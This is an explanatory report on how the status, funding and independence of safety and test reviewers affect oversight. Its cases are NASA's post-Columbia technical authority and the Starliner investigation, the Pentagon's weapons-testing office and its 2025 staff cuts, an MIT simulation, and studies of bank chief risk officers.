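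Imagine a safety engineer who is worried about falling foam. She has no laboratory and no budget for a test, while the programme's engineers have test data, computer models, a contractor's specialists and a long list of flights that landed safely after losing foam. If she objects, a manager will reasonably ask for evidence, and she will need the programme's help to get it. If she persists without evidence and the shuttle lands safely, as it nearly always does, people may take her less seriously next time.

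She might therefore agree with the programme even if she has no friends there and doesn't want a job in it. This is different from capture, because she may still think the foam is dangerous but be unable to show it. Conflict-of-interest rules would not help her, but a budget for testing might.

Something similar happened during Columbia's last flight, when engineers assessing the damage asked for images of the shuttle and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that there was a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board thought the programme should instead have had to prove that the shuttle was safe.

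The team relied on Crater, a computer model Boeing used to estimate damage from debris. Boeing's experts on the model worked in Huntington Beach, California, but the company had recently moved the work to Houston. According to an October 2002 risk assessment, the move would make flights riskier because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Columbia's flight was the first on which the Houston engineers ran the analysis without guidance from Huntington Beach.

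The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed to handle. The engineers mentioned a large mismatch, but at the bottom of a crowded slide. Neither they nor the managers asked Huntington Beach for help. Safety staff sat on the damage team and attended the main management meetings, where they were largely silent. A reviewer who had used Crater might well have questioned the result.

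The safety offices also had more work than they could do properly. NASA listed 4,222 shuttle items in its most critical category, where failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. The head of the shuttle programme, who was responsible for its overall safety, had a safety staff of one.

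Low status probably made all this worse. If good engineers avoid a safety office, its analysis gets weaker, managers pay less attention to it, and other good engineers have less reason to join. But the board's evidence is not enough to separate the effect of low status from the effect of the budget cuts, which also removed development engineers. A well-regarded safety office with no money might have raised almost as few concerns.

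The board pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks launches for the US Air Force, as an example of reviewers with enough resources. It had its own laboratories and about 2,200 technical staff, who could do their own calculations. Its engineers followed each rocket from the design requirements to the post-flight analysis, and before launch it sent the Air Force a letter stating whether the vehicle was ready. The board cited a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this review, against 14.6% for commercial launches. These figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and the two groups of launches may have differed in other ways, so the review may not explain the whole gap.

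### The Independent Technical Authority

The board recommended that NASA create a technical authority with control over the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board separately asked for the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

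NASA responded with the Independent Technical Authority, under its Chief Engineer. NASA had abolished the post of Chief Engineer when it created the new safety office in 1986, but had since restored it. The Chief Engineer gave "warrants" to senior engineers, making each responsible for the technical requirements in a particular area. Programme budgets did not pay for these warrant holders, so a manager who wanted a waiver could not threaten their funding.

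There were too few warrant holders to follow every project closely, so they relied on "trusted agents", engineers still doing project work. If a project wanted to fly with a leaky valve, the warrant holder might ask a trusted agent on the project what had caused the leak. Like the valve engineer on loan to the safety group, the agent would know a great deal but have close ties to the project.

NASA had therefore protected the person who made the decision, but not necessarily the people who supplied the facts. This was still better than protecting neither, because a warrant holder could compare several agents' accounts or ask someone from another project, and could refuse the waiver if the answers were poor. But the warrant holder would find it harder to notice a problem that no agent had mentioned. Researchers at MIT built a simulation of the arrangement to study such weaknesses.

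NASA soon replaced the Independent Technical Authority with a broader system, which it still uses. As NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* describes it, technical authority starts with the Administrator, who heads the agency, and has three branches: engineering, safety, and health and medicine. Each branch's chief at headquarters delegates it to the directors of NASA's centres, who delegate it to selected staff. These staff give an independent view of a project and approve or reject waivers to the requirements they are responsible for. The project manager remains responsible for the project's safety.

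This gives the head of safety formal power that the office created in 1986 lacked. It also spreads authority among engineers at the centres, who are more likely to know the hardware than a small group in Washington. But it differs from the board's design, in which headquarters would have paid for a single authority. An engineer who refuses a waiver today may work in the same building as the people who wanted it, and her centre may depend on their project for much of its work.

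Engineers don't have to make a career of reviewing under this arrangement, because they can hold a delegation in one post and move to another without it. This could spare reviewers the stigma of the old safety offices, but it also means that an engineer who asks for a waiver this year may be granting them later. Her independence as a reviewer will depend on who decides her promotion, which the delegation doesn't specify.

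### The NASA Engineering and Safety Center

NASA also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to give its reviewers the analytic capacity they had lacked. The centre independently tests and analyses high-risk projects. It has a permanent core staff, borrows specialists from across NASA, and brings in some engineers on long-term rotational assignments.

The borrowed specialists work in teams organised by discipline, such as propulsion or materials. A senior expert called a technical fellow leads each team, and the members come from different NASA centres. If a project has trouble with a valve, the fellow can look for a specialist who had no part in designing it. A representative at each centre deals with problems there and can raise them with the wider organisation.

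Michael Blythe became the centre's deputy director for safety in 2009, after decades as a NASA engineer. He attended the safety reviews before every NASA launch and chaired boards that followed projects for years. He also did engineering. *Safety First*, an undated NASA profile, describes his role as the lead for avionics (a spacecraft's electronics) on a study of the risks of loading very cold propellants after the crew has boarded. A reviewer in such a post can keep up his technical skills without returning to a development role.

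A specialist on a short loan keeps her usual job, as the Navy's borrowed submarine auditors do. But an engineer who spends years at the centre may need a new post afterwards, possibly on a project she has criticised. If the centre is known as a step towards senior jobs, however, good engineers will compete to go there, as they do for Naval Reactors' field offices.

The NASA overview of the centre doesn't say how long these assignments lasted or what jobs people took afterwards. This gap matters because the centre is the closest thing at NASA to planned role rotation. A list of former staff and their next three jobs would be better evidence of the centre's status than speeches about safety.

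Blythe thought the centre was more respected than it had been five years earlier. He said he had seen engineers' dissenting opinions reach headquarters and managers listen to them. He was well placed to see this, but he was a senior member of the centre speaking in a NASA profile. When the centre was new, two outside specialists, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, were surprised that it did not include system safety engineering, and said that it had no procedures yet for reviewing the system safety of all programmes.

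### The Starliner test flight

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on its first crewed test. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and the crew temporarily could not fully control the spacecraft. They recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether Starliner could safely bring the astronauts home. NASA sent it back empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

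NASA chartered an independent team to investigate the Starliner flight and published its findings in February 2026. The team interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers. Some thought they had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). One said that arguing against the prevailing view felt like "pushing a rock uphill". NASA staff outside the Commercial Crew Program, which managed the contract, felt shut out of important decisions, while the programme's own staff felt overwhelmed by outside input, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026).

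The programme's managers had incentives to be optimistic about Starliner. NASA wanted two companies that could fly astronauts to the station, so that it could still send them if one company had to stop flying. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's Administrator in December 2025, wrote that witnesses commonly believed the managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. If so, managers who delayed the flight for a good safety reason would have risked their own reputations.

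After the flight, the Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that Isaacman called this inconsistent with NASA's safety culture. NASA also failed to declare a mishap at the time, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation, even though the cost was a hundred times the threshold for the most serious mishap category. Like the division chief at Johnson two decades earlier, the programme's managers had to judge events in which they had a large stake.

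NASA's reviewers again lacked information. Under its contract with Boeing, NASA had deliberately taken a hands-off approach to Starliner's development. Isaacman said this left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft with confidence, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The 1996 shuttle contract had also replaced detailed oversight with more distant monitoring.

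During the Columbia mission in 2003, the safety staff were mostly silent and managers dismissed the engineers' concerns. In 2024, by contrast, people argued so fiercely that interviewees remembered yelling in meetings, and NASA eventually chose the more cautious way to bring the crew home. The investigators found that crew safety was the main subject of discussion throughout. The process was unpleasant and badly organised, but dissenters had enough standing to keep the question open.

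### Has the status of safety work recovered?

There is no good evidence that safety careers at NASA have regained prestige since the Columbia accident. The head of safety gained formal authority afterward, and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center gave reviewers access to better analysis. Both changes should have made the work more attractive. But status also depends on who applies for the jobs and how their careers turn out, and the main evidence about NASA since 2003 concerns its culture instead.

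BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) provides a baseline for that culture, using a survey from early 2004 to which about 45% of NASA's employees responded. It reported that staff were strongly committed to safety in principle but not fully comfortable about raising concerns with managers. The questions covered such things as trust in managers and willingness to speak up to a colleague, so an engineer could answer all of them favourably and still regard a transfer to the safety office as a demotion.

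In its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel saw "meaningful progress" on its earlier recommendations, which covered matters such as leadership and risk management. The panel was more worried in its next report, published in February 2026, and named technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges. It wanted that authority to be independent of cost and schedule, consistent across programmes, properly funded and backed by leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The panel still praised NASA's efforts to improve risk management during a turbulent year.

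Much of the turbulence came from staff losses. Space Explored's *NASA can build what's next, but replacing decades of experience is harder* (2026) reported that NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, roughly 22% of its workforce, including safety specialists. The cuts affected 25 of NASA's 36 largest projects, and some of those projects had fewer experienced people to review technical decisions. The panel expected the workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

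These cuts affect engineers who build systems as well as those who review them, so they do not show that NASA values safety work less than other engineering. They may still weaken safety work, because NASA now relies heavily on borrowed specialists to review its projects. A project manager who loses the team's best thruster engineer will want to replace her before lending anyone to a safety assessment.

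A Senate Commerce Committee document attacking the administration's budget plans described a "culture of fear" at NASA and reported that a whistleblower feared an astronaut would die within a few years. An anonymous warning in a political dispute is weak evidence about the agency as a whole, but it suggests that some staff did not feel able to raise concerns openly.

Isaacman has promised to rebuild NASA's technical skills, partly by converting contractor jobs into civil service posts. In its response to the panel's report, NASA described these conversions as part of a wider effort to restore core competencies. They could reverse some of the loss of expertise that began with the shuttle contract. Whether they help the safety offices depends on how many of the new civil servants work there and how good they are.

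The headquarters safety office had an acting chief from December 2025 to August 2026. That is a long time for a post with so much formal authority, but NASA also had acting administrators for most of 2025, so the delay in filling it may reflect general disorder more than a low opinion of safety.

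## How do defence test organisations combine officers on short tours with permanent staff?

The US armed forces rely partly on serving officers to test new weapons. These officers know what a weapon has to do in the field, but they usually stay in a test job for only a few years, much less time than a weapon takes to develop. In June 2025, the average expected time to deliver an initial capability was about 12 years across 79 major programmes, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Civilian staff and an outside research institute therefore keep much of the knowledge of test methods and past results. In 2025 the Pentagon cut most of the civilian posts in its central test office, and the effects give some idea of what permanent staff contribute.

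### Who tests a weapon?

The programme office is responsible for buying a weapon and delivering it on time. The office and the manufacturer do much of the developmental testing, which is meant to show designers what needs fixing. If a new missile's motor cracks in the cold, engineers should find out at this stage and change the motor.

In operational testing, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic combat conditions. Each service has an agency for this: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. These agencies are separate from the programme office but belong to the service that wants the weapon. The Navy's agency, for example, advises the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, according to AcqNotes. The Army's command also runs developmental tests, so the services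 differ in how much they separate developmental from operational testing.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the agencies from the Pentagon. Its staff approve test plans, observe tests and judge the results, but mostly leave the services to run the tests. They also monitor live-fire testing, in which testers might shoot at an armoured vehicle to learn whether its crew would survive. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after reports that the officials who bought weapons had conflicts of interest in overseeing the tests, and that new weapons had performed poorly in service.

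### How the law separates testers from developers

Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent, and must tell Congress why if he or she dismisses the director. The director and staff are independent of all officials responsible for acquisition, and the director can take concerns to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The director may advise on developmental testing but cannot be responsible for it, which prevents one form of self-review.

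Suppose the Army wants to buy thousands of a new missile. Before testing starts, the director must approve the operational test plan in writing, including its budget. Troops then fire missiles from a small first production batch, and the director reports on whether the test was adequate and whether the missile is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon cannot make a final decision on full production until the Secretary and the defence committees in Congress have that report. The committees must receive the same text as the Secretary.

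The law requires DOT&E to report its findings, but the Pentagon can buy a missile even if those findings show that it often fails. DOT&E therefore has less power than a NASA official who can refuse a waiver, though Congress will know that the Pentagon went ahead despite the warning.

The U.S. Code also bars the manufacturer's employees from taking part in the operational test, unless they would do the same work in combat. For example, a company technician who would repair the launcher at the front can repair it during the test. The director cannot hire outside advisers who helped develop, produce or test the weapon for the military, unless he or she explains in writing why he or she thinks they will be impartial. The Pentagon's inspector general reviews these exceptions.

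Each programme pays for its own operational tests. But DOT&E has a separate entry in the President's budget, so it does not depend on programmes for money the way NASA's safety offices did.

These provisions do not restrict where a serving officer may work before or after a test job. A crew that helped engineers improve a radar could therefore later judge it. DOT&E dealt with this problem in tests of a radar upgrade for the E-3 AWACS, a surveillance aircraft, by insisting on typical crews. The Air Force left out people who had flown on the engineering and developmental test flights.

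### An officer's test tour

An infantry officer who has led soldiers armed with anti-tank missiles might join the Army's test command, probably for two to four years. She knows that soldiers carry a missile for miles, knock it against things and fire it when they are tired. She might help to write a realistic test, watch troops use the missile and draft part of the evaluation.

Her superiors at the test command write her performance evaluations, so the programme manager cannot punish her directly for a critical finding. But a board of senior Army officers will decide whether to promote her, and her next job will probably be with an Army unit or on an Army staff. If the Army badly wants the missile, she may worry about getting a reputation for delaying it.

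She moves between using weapons and reviewing them, much as sailors do on shore tours at Naval Reactors, so this is not role rotation. She has no design of her own to defend and no design team to rejoin. An officer who specialises in acquisition might move between a programme office and a test agency, and would then have ties more like the valve engineer's.

The services' testers appear to be less demanding than DOT&E. In 1997 GAO examined the testing of 13 weapons and found that DOT&E often pushed for more testing over the objections of the services' testers. For example, the Air Force wanted to postpone a mass parachute drop from C-17 transport aircraft until after the decision on full production. DOT&E insisted on a test beforehand, which confirmed that the air behind aircraft flying in close formation could make parachutes swing or collapse, and that this could kill or seriously injure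 the paratroopers.

Career pressure is only one possible reason for the services' reluctance. Their officials told GAO that the extra tests were unnecessary or too much for their limited resources, and testers unconcerned about their careers might have raised the same objections. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel also complained that DOT&E's oversight was excessive. The services' testers did not always side with the programme, either. During tests of the Javelin anti-tank missile, the Army's test agency wanted another test of the launcher's reliability, and DOT&E supported the agency against the programme manager.

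Another Javelin test shows why field experience is useful. Troops had to carry missiles a realistic distance before firing them, and some then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness. Army infantry officers would have known that soldiers carry their missiles, but the requirement for the march came from DOT&E. Testers who know what a realistic test looks like may still need someone with enough authority to demand it.

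DOT&E has some serving officers. In its *Manpower Study Results*, written in wartime, the office asked for three more to preserve a "current operational perspective". It would accept civilians who had held operational commands if the services could not spare the officers. The office evidently valued recent field experience but needed the extra people more.

An officer at DOT&E may be in a more awkward position than one at a service agency, because she may have to criticise her own service's weapon to the Secretary of Defense and then return to that service. Colonel James Burton, who oversaw weapons testing for the Pentagon, became known for fighting officials over tests of the Army's Bradley armoured vehicle. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* describes officials rigging tests and manipulating data during the vehicle's development. Most testers probably never face such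 a dispute, but ambitious officers are likely to remember Burton's.

### Do test jobs help an officer's career?

There appears to be no good public comparison of promotion rates between officers who have held test jobs and similar officers who have not. A simple comparison could mislead anyway, because if a service sent its weaker officers to test jobs, they would win fewer promotions even if the jobs did not hurt their careers.

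The available evidence is indirect. Frank Kendall, then in charge of Pentagon acquisition, designated the chief tester's job on each major programme as a "key leadership position", to be held by an official of a set rank. Three years later, fewer than half of the major weapons and information technology programmes had assigned such an official, according to Inside Defense. Filling the jobs does not seem to have been urgent, though a shortage of qualified people could also explain the delay. These were developmental testers inside programmes, so the figure is weak evidence about the independent agencies.

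In the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), an expert panel thought it unreasonable to expect advanced statistical training of officers, because they change assignments as they are promoted and need other kinds of education to succeed in their new posts. An officer who spends years mastering test statistics may be less prepared to command a battalion. Rickover had fought the same system of frequent moves.

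Testing can be high-status work, as it is for test pilots. The services choose them competitively and send them to specialised schools for about a year, and NASA selected its first seven astronauts from among military test pilots. Robert Behler, a longtime test pilot, led DOT&E during the first Trump administration, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

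But a test pilot's prestige probably comes mostly from the flying, the danger and the difficulty of getting the job. Many test pilots also work closely with the aircraft's builders. A pilot who discovers that an aircraft shakes at high speed helps the engineers fix it, and everyone on the programme can be grateful. An officer who records how often a radio breaks down may prevent as many deaths, but has no comparable school to attend and no similar path to becoming an astronaut.

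Test pilots have prestige, but they still need help from specialists. A superb pilot may not know how many flights it takes to show that a new radar is better than the old one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports that Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, said the office helped to educate test pilots and others in matters such as choosing a sample of flights "without breaking the budget".

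### What permanent staff remember

DOT&E's main reviewers are its "action officers", who assess individual weapons programmes. Despite the title, most are civilians. An action officer reviews many drafts of a programme's test plan, checks that the test followed the plan, and decides whether the data support the conclusions. If she stays for ten years, she can remember why the testers dropped a particular trial, even after several Army officers have moved to other posts.

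When the office wrote its manpower study, the number of action officers had hardly changed since 1983, although new laws and duties had nearly doubled the work. The office asked for 22 more staff, 18 of them civilians.

It has also depended heavily on the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation that works for the government. IDA manages the Pentagon's raw test data, so its analysts can compare a new version of a missile with an old one long after the officers who tested the old one have left. Laura Freeman, a statistician at IDA, built a team of statisticians, psychologists and engineers to work on test methods. A psychologist might, for example, study whether a tired crew can understand a warning on a screen.

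The National Research Council panel gave an example of a mistake that such specialists could prevent. Officials wanted tests to demonstrate, with a given level of confidence, that a replacement part was at least as reliable as the old one. To meet this requirement, the developers had to make the new part far more reliable than the old one, possibly at an unreasonable cost.

Suppose, for example, that the old part works 90% of the time, and officials want 90% confidence that the new one is at least as good. If they allow no failures, the new part must work 22 times in a row, because a part that works 90% of the time has only about a 10% chance of doing so (0.9^22 ≈ 0.098). A new part exactly as good as the old one would therefore fail the test about nine times in ten. To have an 80% chance of passing, a new part would have to work about 99% of the time, with a tenth as many failures as the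 old part.

An officer on a three-year tour could learn this lesson in an afternoon, but recognising similar problems in an unfamiliar test is harder. In 1998 the panel knew of only one full-time employee with doctoral-level training in statistics across the three largest service test agencies. It recommended more statistical training for civilian staff, who could stay long enough to use it. It also warned that statisticians needed time to learn about weapons and military procedures, so hiring an academic for a few weeks would not be enough.

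Having permanent experts does not guarantee good tests. The panel reported that many testers expected statisticians to demand impossibly large samples, even though good statistical design can make a test smaller. Years later, DOT&E wrote that the military's testers still did not use statistical methods consistently.

### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. He also gave officials seven days to end all contractor support, including IDA's, though the office could ask to restore some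 of it after 60 days.

The Pentagon said the changes would return DOT&E to the oversight role that Congress had intended and place more trust in the services. This argument has some merit, since Zacharias acknowledged that the office did work the law did not specify, such as promoting new testing technology. Kendall, who later became Air Force Secretary, called the office valuable but "burdensome", and told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it might make some sense to scale it back because its scope had grown.

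GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's authorised civilian positions before and after the order:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
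| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

GAO put the May 2025 total at 126 positions, according to Military Times, although the units listed add up to 89. The difference probably includes positions in two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. By January 2026 the cyber group had regained nearly all its positions, but the land warfare group still had only about a quarter of its earlier number.

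The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 from 2021 to 2024. The staff cuts do not explain the whole reduction, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. DOT&E also decided that some programmes no longer needed its oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. An overworked office might make that decision more readily.

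The remaining staff had more to do even though the list was shorter. The 2024 list had about two programmes for every civilian position authorised in May 2025. The 2025 list had nearly six for every position left in June, and almost four after the partial recovery. These are rough averages because some positions were administrative.

Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know well, or both. Military Times reported that the gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, such as jamming an enemy's radar. Someone who has spent years testing ships can check that a report on a jammer is complete, but may not notice that the test used an outdated enemy radar.

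The end of contractor support also disrupted access to IDA's test data for about two months, which made it harder for the remaining action officers to take over from departed colleagues. A cut in secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified weapons.

DOT&E also lost rank. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the career civil service, and ranked roughly with two-star generals. After the cuts, action officers one level lower, with no supervisory authority, took on the deputies' duties alongside their own. GAO reported that the senior deputies had put DOT&E "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). A general may be less inclined to listen to a request for ten more test firings if it comes from someone several ranks below.

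The deputies had also provided continuity, since directors are political appointees and change with administrations. Carroll Quade, a Navy test official, took over the director's duties in May 2025, and Amy Henninger became director on 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. Henninger had built weapons simulations at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas and later advised DOT&E on software and cybersecurity, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*. She knows both development and testing, but she cannot by herself replace the deputies' memory of how earlier directors handled the same programmes.

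GAO's findings are good evidence that officers on tours could not easily replace the permanent staff who were lost. The order kept 15 military posts, but the office ran short of specialists and temporarily lost access to its records. The Pentagon cut civilians, contractors and senior posts together, however, so it is hard to tell which cut did the most harm. Much of the evidence also comes from action officers describing their own workload, and they would benefit from a larger office.

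GAO warned of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, but did not identify any such weapon. These faults may take years to come to light, especially if nobody uses the weapon in combat. The risk could be higher for weapons on the Pentagon's faster "middle tier" development route. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle-tier programmes, and its action officers worried that the services might use the route to avoid tests.

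Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, and to provide for support from research centres such as IDA. It also ordered a report on how the cuts had affected testing. The Pentagon missed the deadline and had not delivered the report by May 2026. GAO made no formal recommendations, but asked lawmakers to consider whether the deputies should regain their former rank and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data, so that its reviewers do not depend on a contractor for access.

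## Does the status of safety work affect how well it is done?

High status could improve safety work through a feedback loop. Suppose NASA persuades its most admired propulsion engineer to lead reviews of a new rocket engine. Builders already trust her judgement, so when she objects to a weld, they change it. Other good engineers hear about this, conclude that reviewers can make a difference, and apply to join her. Their arrival increases the office's credibility and influence.

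The status of safety work and its quality can also drag each other down, as may have happened in NASA's safety offices before the Columbia accident. If one of a safety office's best engineers leaves and managers replace her with someone no project wanted, development engineers may stop acting on the office's advice, and its best remaining engineers may look for other jobs. This could happen even if the office's budget and place in the organisation stayed the same.

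For *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2007), Dulac, Owens and colleagues at MIT interviewed 44 NASA employees, many of whom described part of this loop. They said when managers give a problem to highly regarded people, everyone else takes it more seriously. They disagreed about why safety careers had low prestige at the time of the Columbia accident. Some partly blamed reviewers for pointing out problems without offering solutions, while others said reviewers seemed to lack technical ability or leadership. If reviewers did lack ability, their low status was partly deserved, and grander titles would not have helped.

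### A simulation of NASA's Independent Technical Authority

In 2005 NASA asked the MIT group to study the risks of the agency's new Independent Technical Authority, in which senior engineers called warrant holders ruled on waivers. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) applies system dynamics, a method of simulating quantities that affect one another over time.

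The group illustrated the method with news spreading among 1,000 people, 10 of whom know it at the start. The rate of spread is the number who know, times the number who don't, divided by the total. This gives about 10 people per unit of time at first (10 × 990 ÷ 1,000) and 250 when 500 people know. The computer uses this rule, which the modeller supplies, to calculate how the number who know changes over time.

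The group divided the NASA model's hundreds of variables among nine linked submodels. These covered the level of risk, the resources for safety, the safety staff's numbers and skills, the ageing of the shuttle, the launch rate, the quality of safety work, learning from incidents, managers' sense of success, and the authority itself. The group tested each submodel separately before connecting them. For example, it checked whether the resources submodel kept safety spending constant when there was no budget or schedule pressure.

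The status loop was in the submodel for the authority. Its variables included the authority's prestige and influence, the attractiveness of a warrant holder's job, and the ability to recruit respected technical leaders. Other submodels could weaken the loop. For instance, a long run of successful launches made managers complacent, so they moved resources away from safety and the quality of safety analyses fell.

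The group ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the inputs that described the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In one run, for example, warrant holders might have better training but fewer resources. Each run simulated 1,000 months, or about 83 years.

In more than 75% of the runs, the authority quickly became highly effective, declined slowly as people grew complacent, and then settled at a level that kept risk low for decades. In the rest, its effectiveness rose just as quickly and then collapsed. The collapses came from combinations of weaknesses, such as too few staff, too little money and too little support from managers. Once the authority had lost enough credibility, the loop ran in reverse and accidents became frequent.

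In the model, if the authority was still credible when an accident happened, NASA turned to it for solutions. If it had already collapsed, NASA put more resources into safety analysis, but the warrant holders no longer had the standing to use the results. They had more problems than they could handle and granted large numbers of waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying. If the model is right, extra money after an accident may come too late to help a safety office that has lost its standing.

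The 75% figure depends on the modellers' starting values and on their choice to vary them by 30%, so it is not an estimate of the real authority's chance of success. A wider range could have given a different share.

The group also found that the authority depended heavily on analyses by NASA and contractor safety staff who were not part of it. Raising the prestige of a few warrant holders might therefore achieve little if the analysts who supplied their information still had low status.

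### Recruitment as an early warning

The group wanted a measurement that would warn NASA before the authority collapsed. The buildup of waivers, an obvious candidate, became noticeable in the simulation only when risk was already rising fast. The number of incidents under investigation responded sooner, but it could look healthy just because nobody was telling the warrant holders about problems.

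The authority's effectiveness and credibility were closely related to when risk began to rise rapidly, but NASA could not measure them directly. Dulac and colleagues therefore proposed watching whether the authority could keep recruiting the "best of the best". They reasoned that employees know well which assignments carry prestige, so good engineers would stop applying soon after the authority began to decline. NASA could track the quality of warrant holders and their helpers, along with turnover and job applications.

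Suppose that six of NASA's ten best propulsion engineers apply for a warrant one year, and none apply two years later. Managers could ask them why, well before waivers accumulate. They would also need to track applications for development jobs of the same grade, because a pay freeze or a hiring spree by private rocket companies could reduce applications for both. Monitoring the two together takes little effort and is sensible even if the rest of the model is wrong.

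### The assumptions behind the model

The simulation cannot show that status causes safety, because the modelers built in the assumptions that prestige attracts able engineers and that able engineers make the authority more effective. *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (2005), an earlier report on the same project by Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, started from the hypothesis that people can model and engineer a safety culture "just like physical systems". But nobody has measured how much prestige it takes to attract a good reviewer in the way that engineers can measure the stiffness of a spring.

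The group drew its assumptions from accident reports, books about NASA, conversations with current and former employees, and Leveson's long association with the agency. The Chief Engineer's office, which ran the authority, paid for part of the research, but the group still reported that the authority could fail badly and listed 250 risks. NASA replaced the authority too soon for anyone to compare the decades simulated in the model with what actually happened.

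### Chief risk officers and bank losses

The best measured evidence comes from banking. Traders and lenders take risks to earn profits, while a risk department judges whether the bank could survive if those risks went badly. The chief risk officer is the executive responsible for risk across the whole bank. Banks are easier to study than reactors or spacecraft because their share prices fall sharply on some days every year.

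Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. Together they held 78% of the assets in the American banking system at the end of 2007. The researchers gave each company a score for every year from 1994 to 2009, based on six facts. Four concerned the chief risk officer:

- whether the company had one
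- whether the officer ranked as an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay

The other two facts were whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had finance experience and whether the committee met more often than average. The researchers combined the six facts using a statistical technique that sets the weights from the data, rather than choosing the weights themselves.

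They measured "tail risk" as the average fall in a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which is about 12 or 13 days. The average was 4.7%. In comparisons between companies, a score one standard deviation higher went with a tail risk 5.4% lower in the following year. In comparisons of each company with itself over time, the difference was 13.2%. For an average company, these differences would mean a fall of about 4.4% and 4.1%, respectively, on those days instead of 4.7%.

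Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Their tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in score. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite Keys and colleagues, who found lower default rates on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay.

These results could reflect reverse causation or a common cause. A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also pay its risk officer well, without the officer having much effect. Some evidence supports this. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had lower scores in later years and did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks did. Their attitude to risk seems to have been hard to change.

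Heavy losses can also raise a risk officer's status. In *Bank Risk Officers Earn Big Bucks* (Treasury & Risk, 2011), a recruiter said that chief risk officers at large institutions could earn $10 million, up from $500,000 in 2001, and that their power had grown in the previous two years. A researcher who looked only at that period might conclude that powerful risk officers are associated with disasters.

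Ellul and Yerramilli tried several ways around the problem. Comparing each company with itself removes permanent differences in culture, but it doesn't rule out a new chief executive who reduces risk and promotes the risk officer at the same time. They therefore predicted each company's score from changes at other companies of similar size between 1998 and 2000, which the company's own change in attitude to risk could not have caused. The link with lower risk remained. This check is useful but much weaker than an experiment, because companies of similar size may also respond to the same rules and markets. The researchers thought both explanations were important and very difficult to separate.

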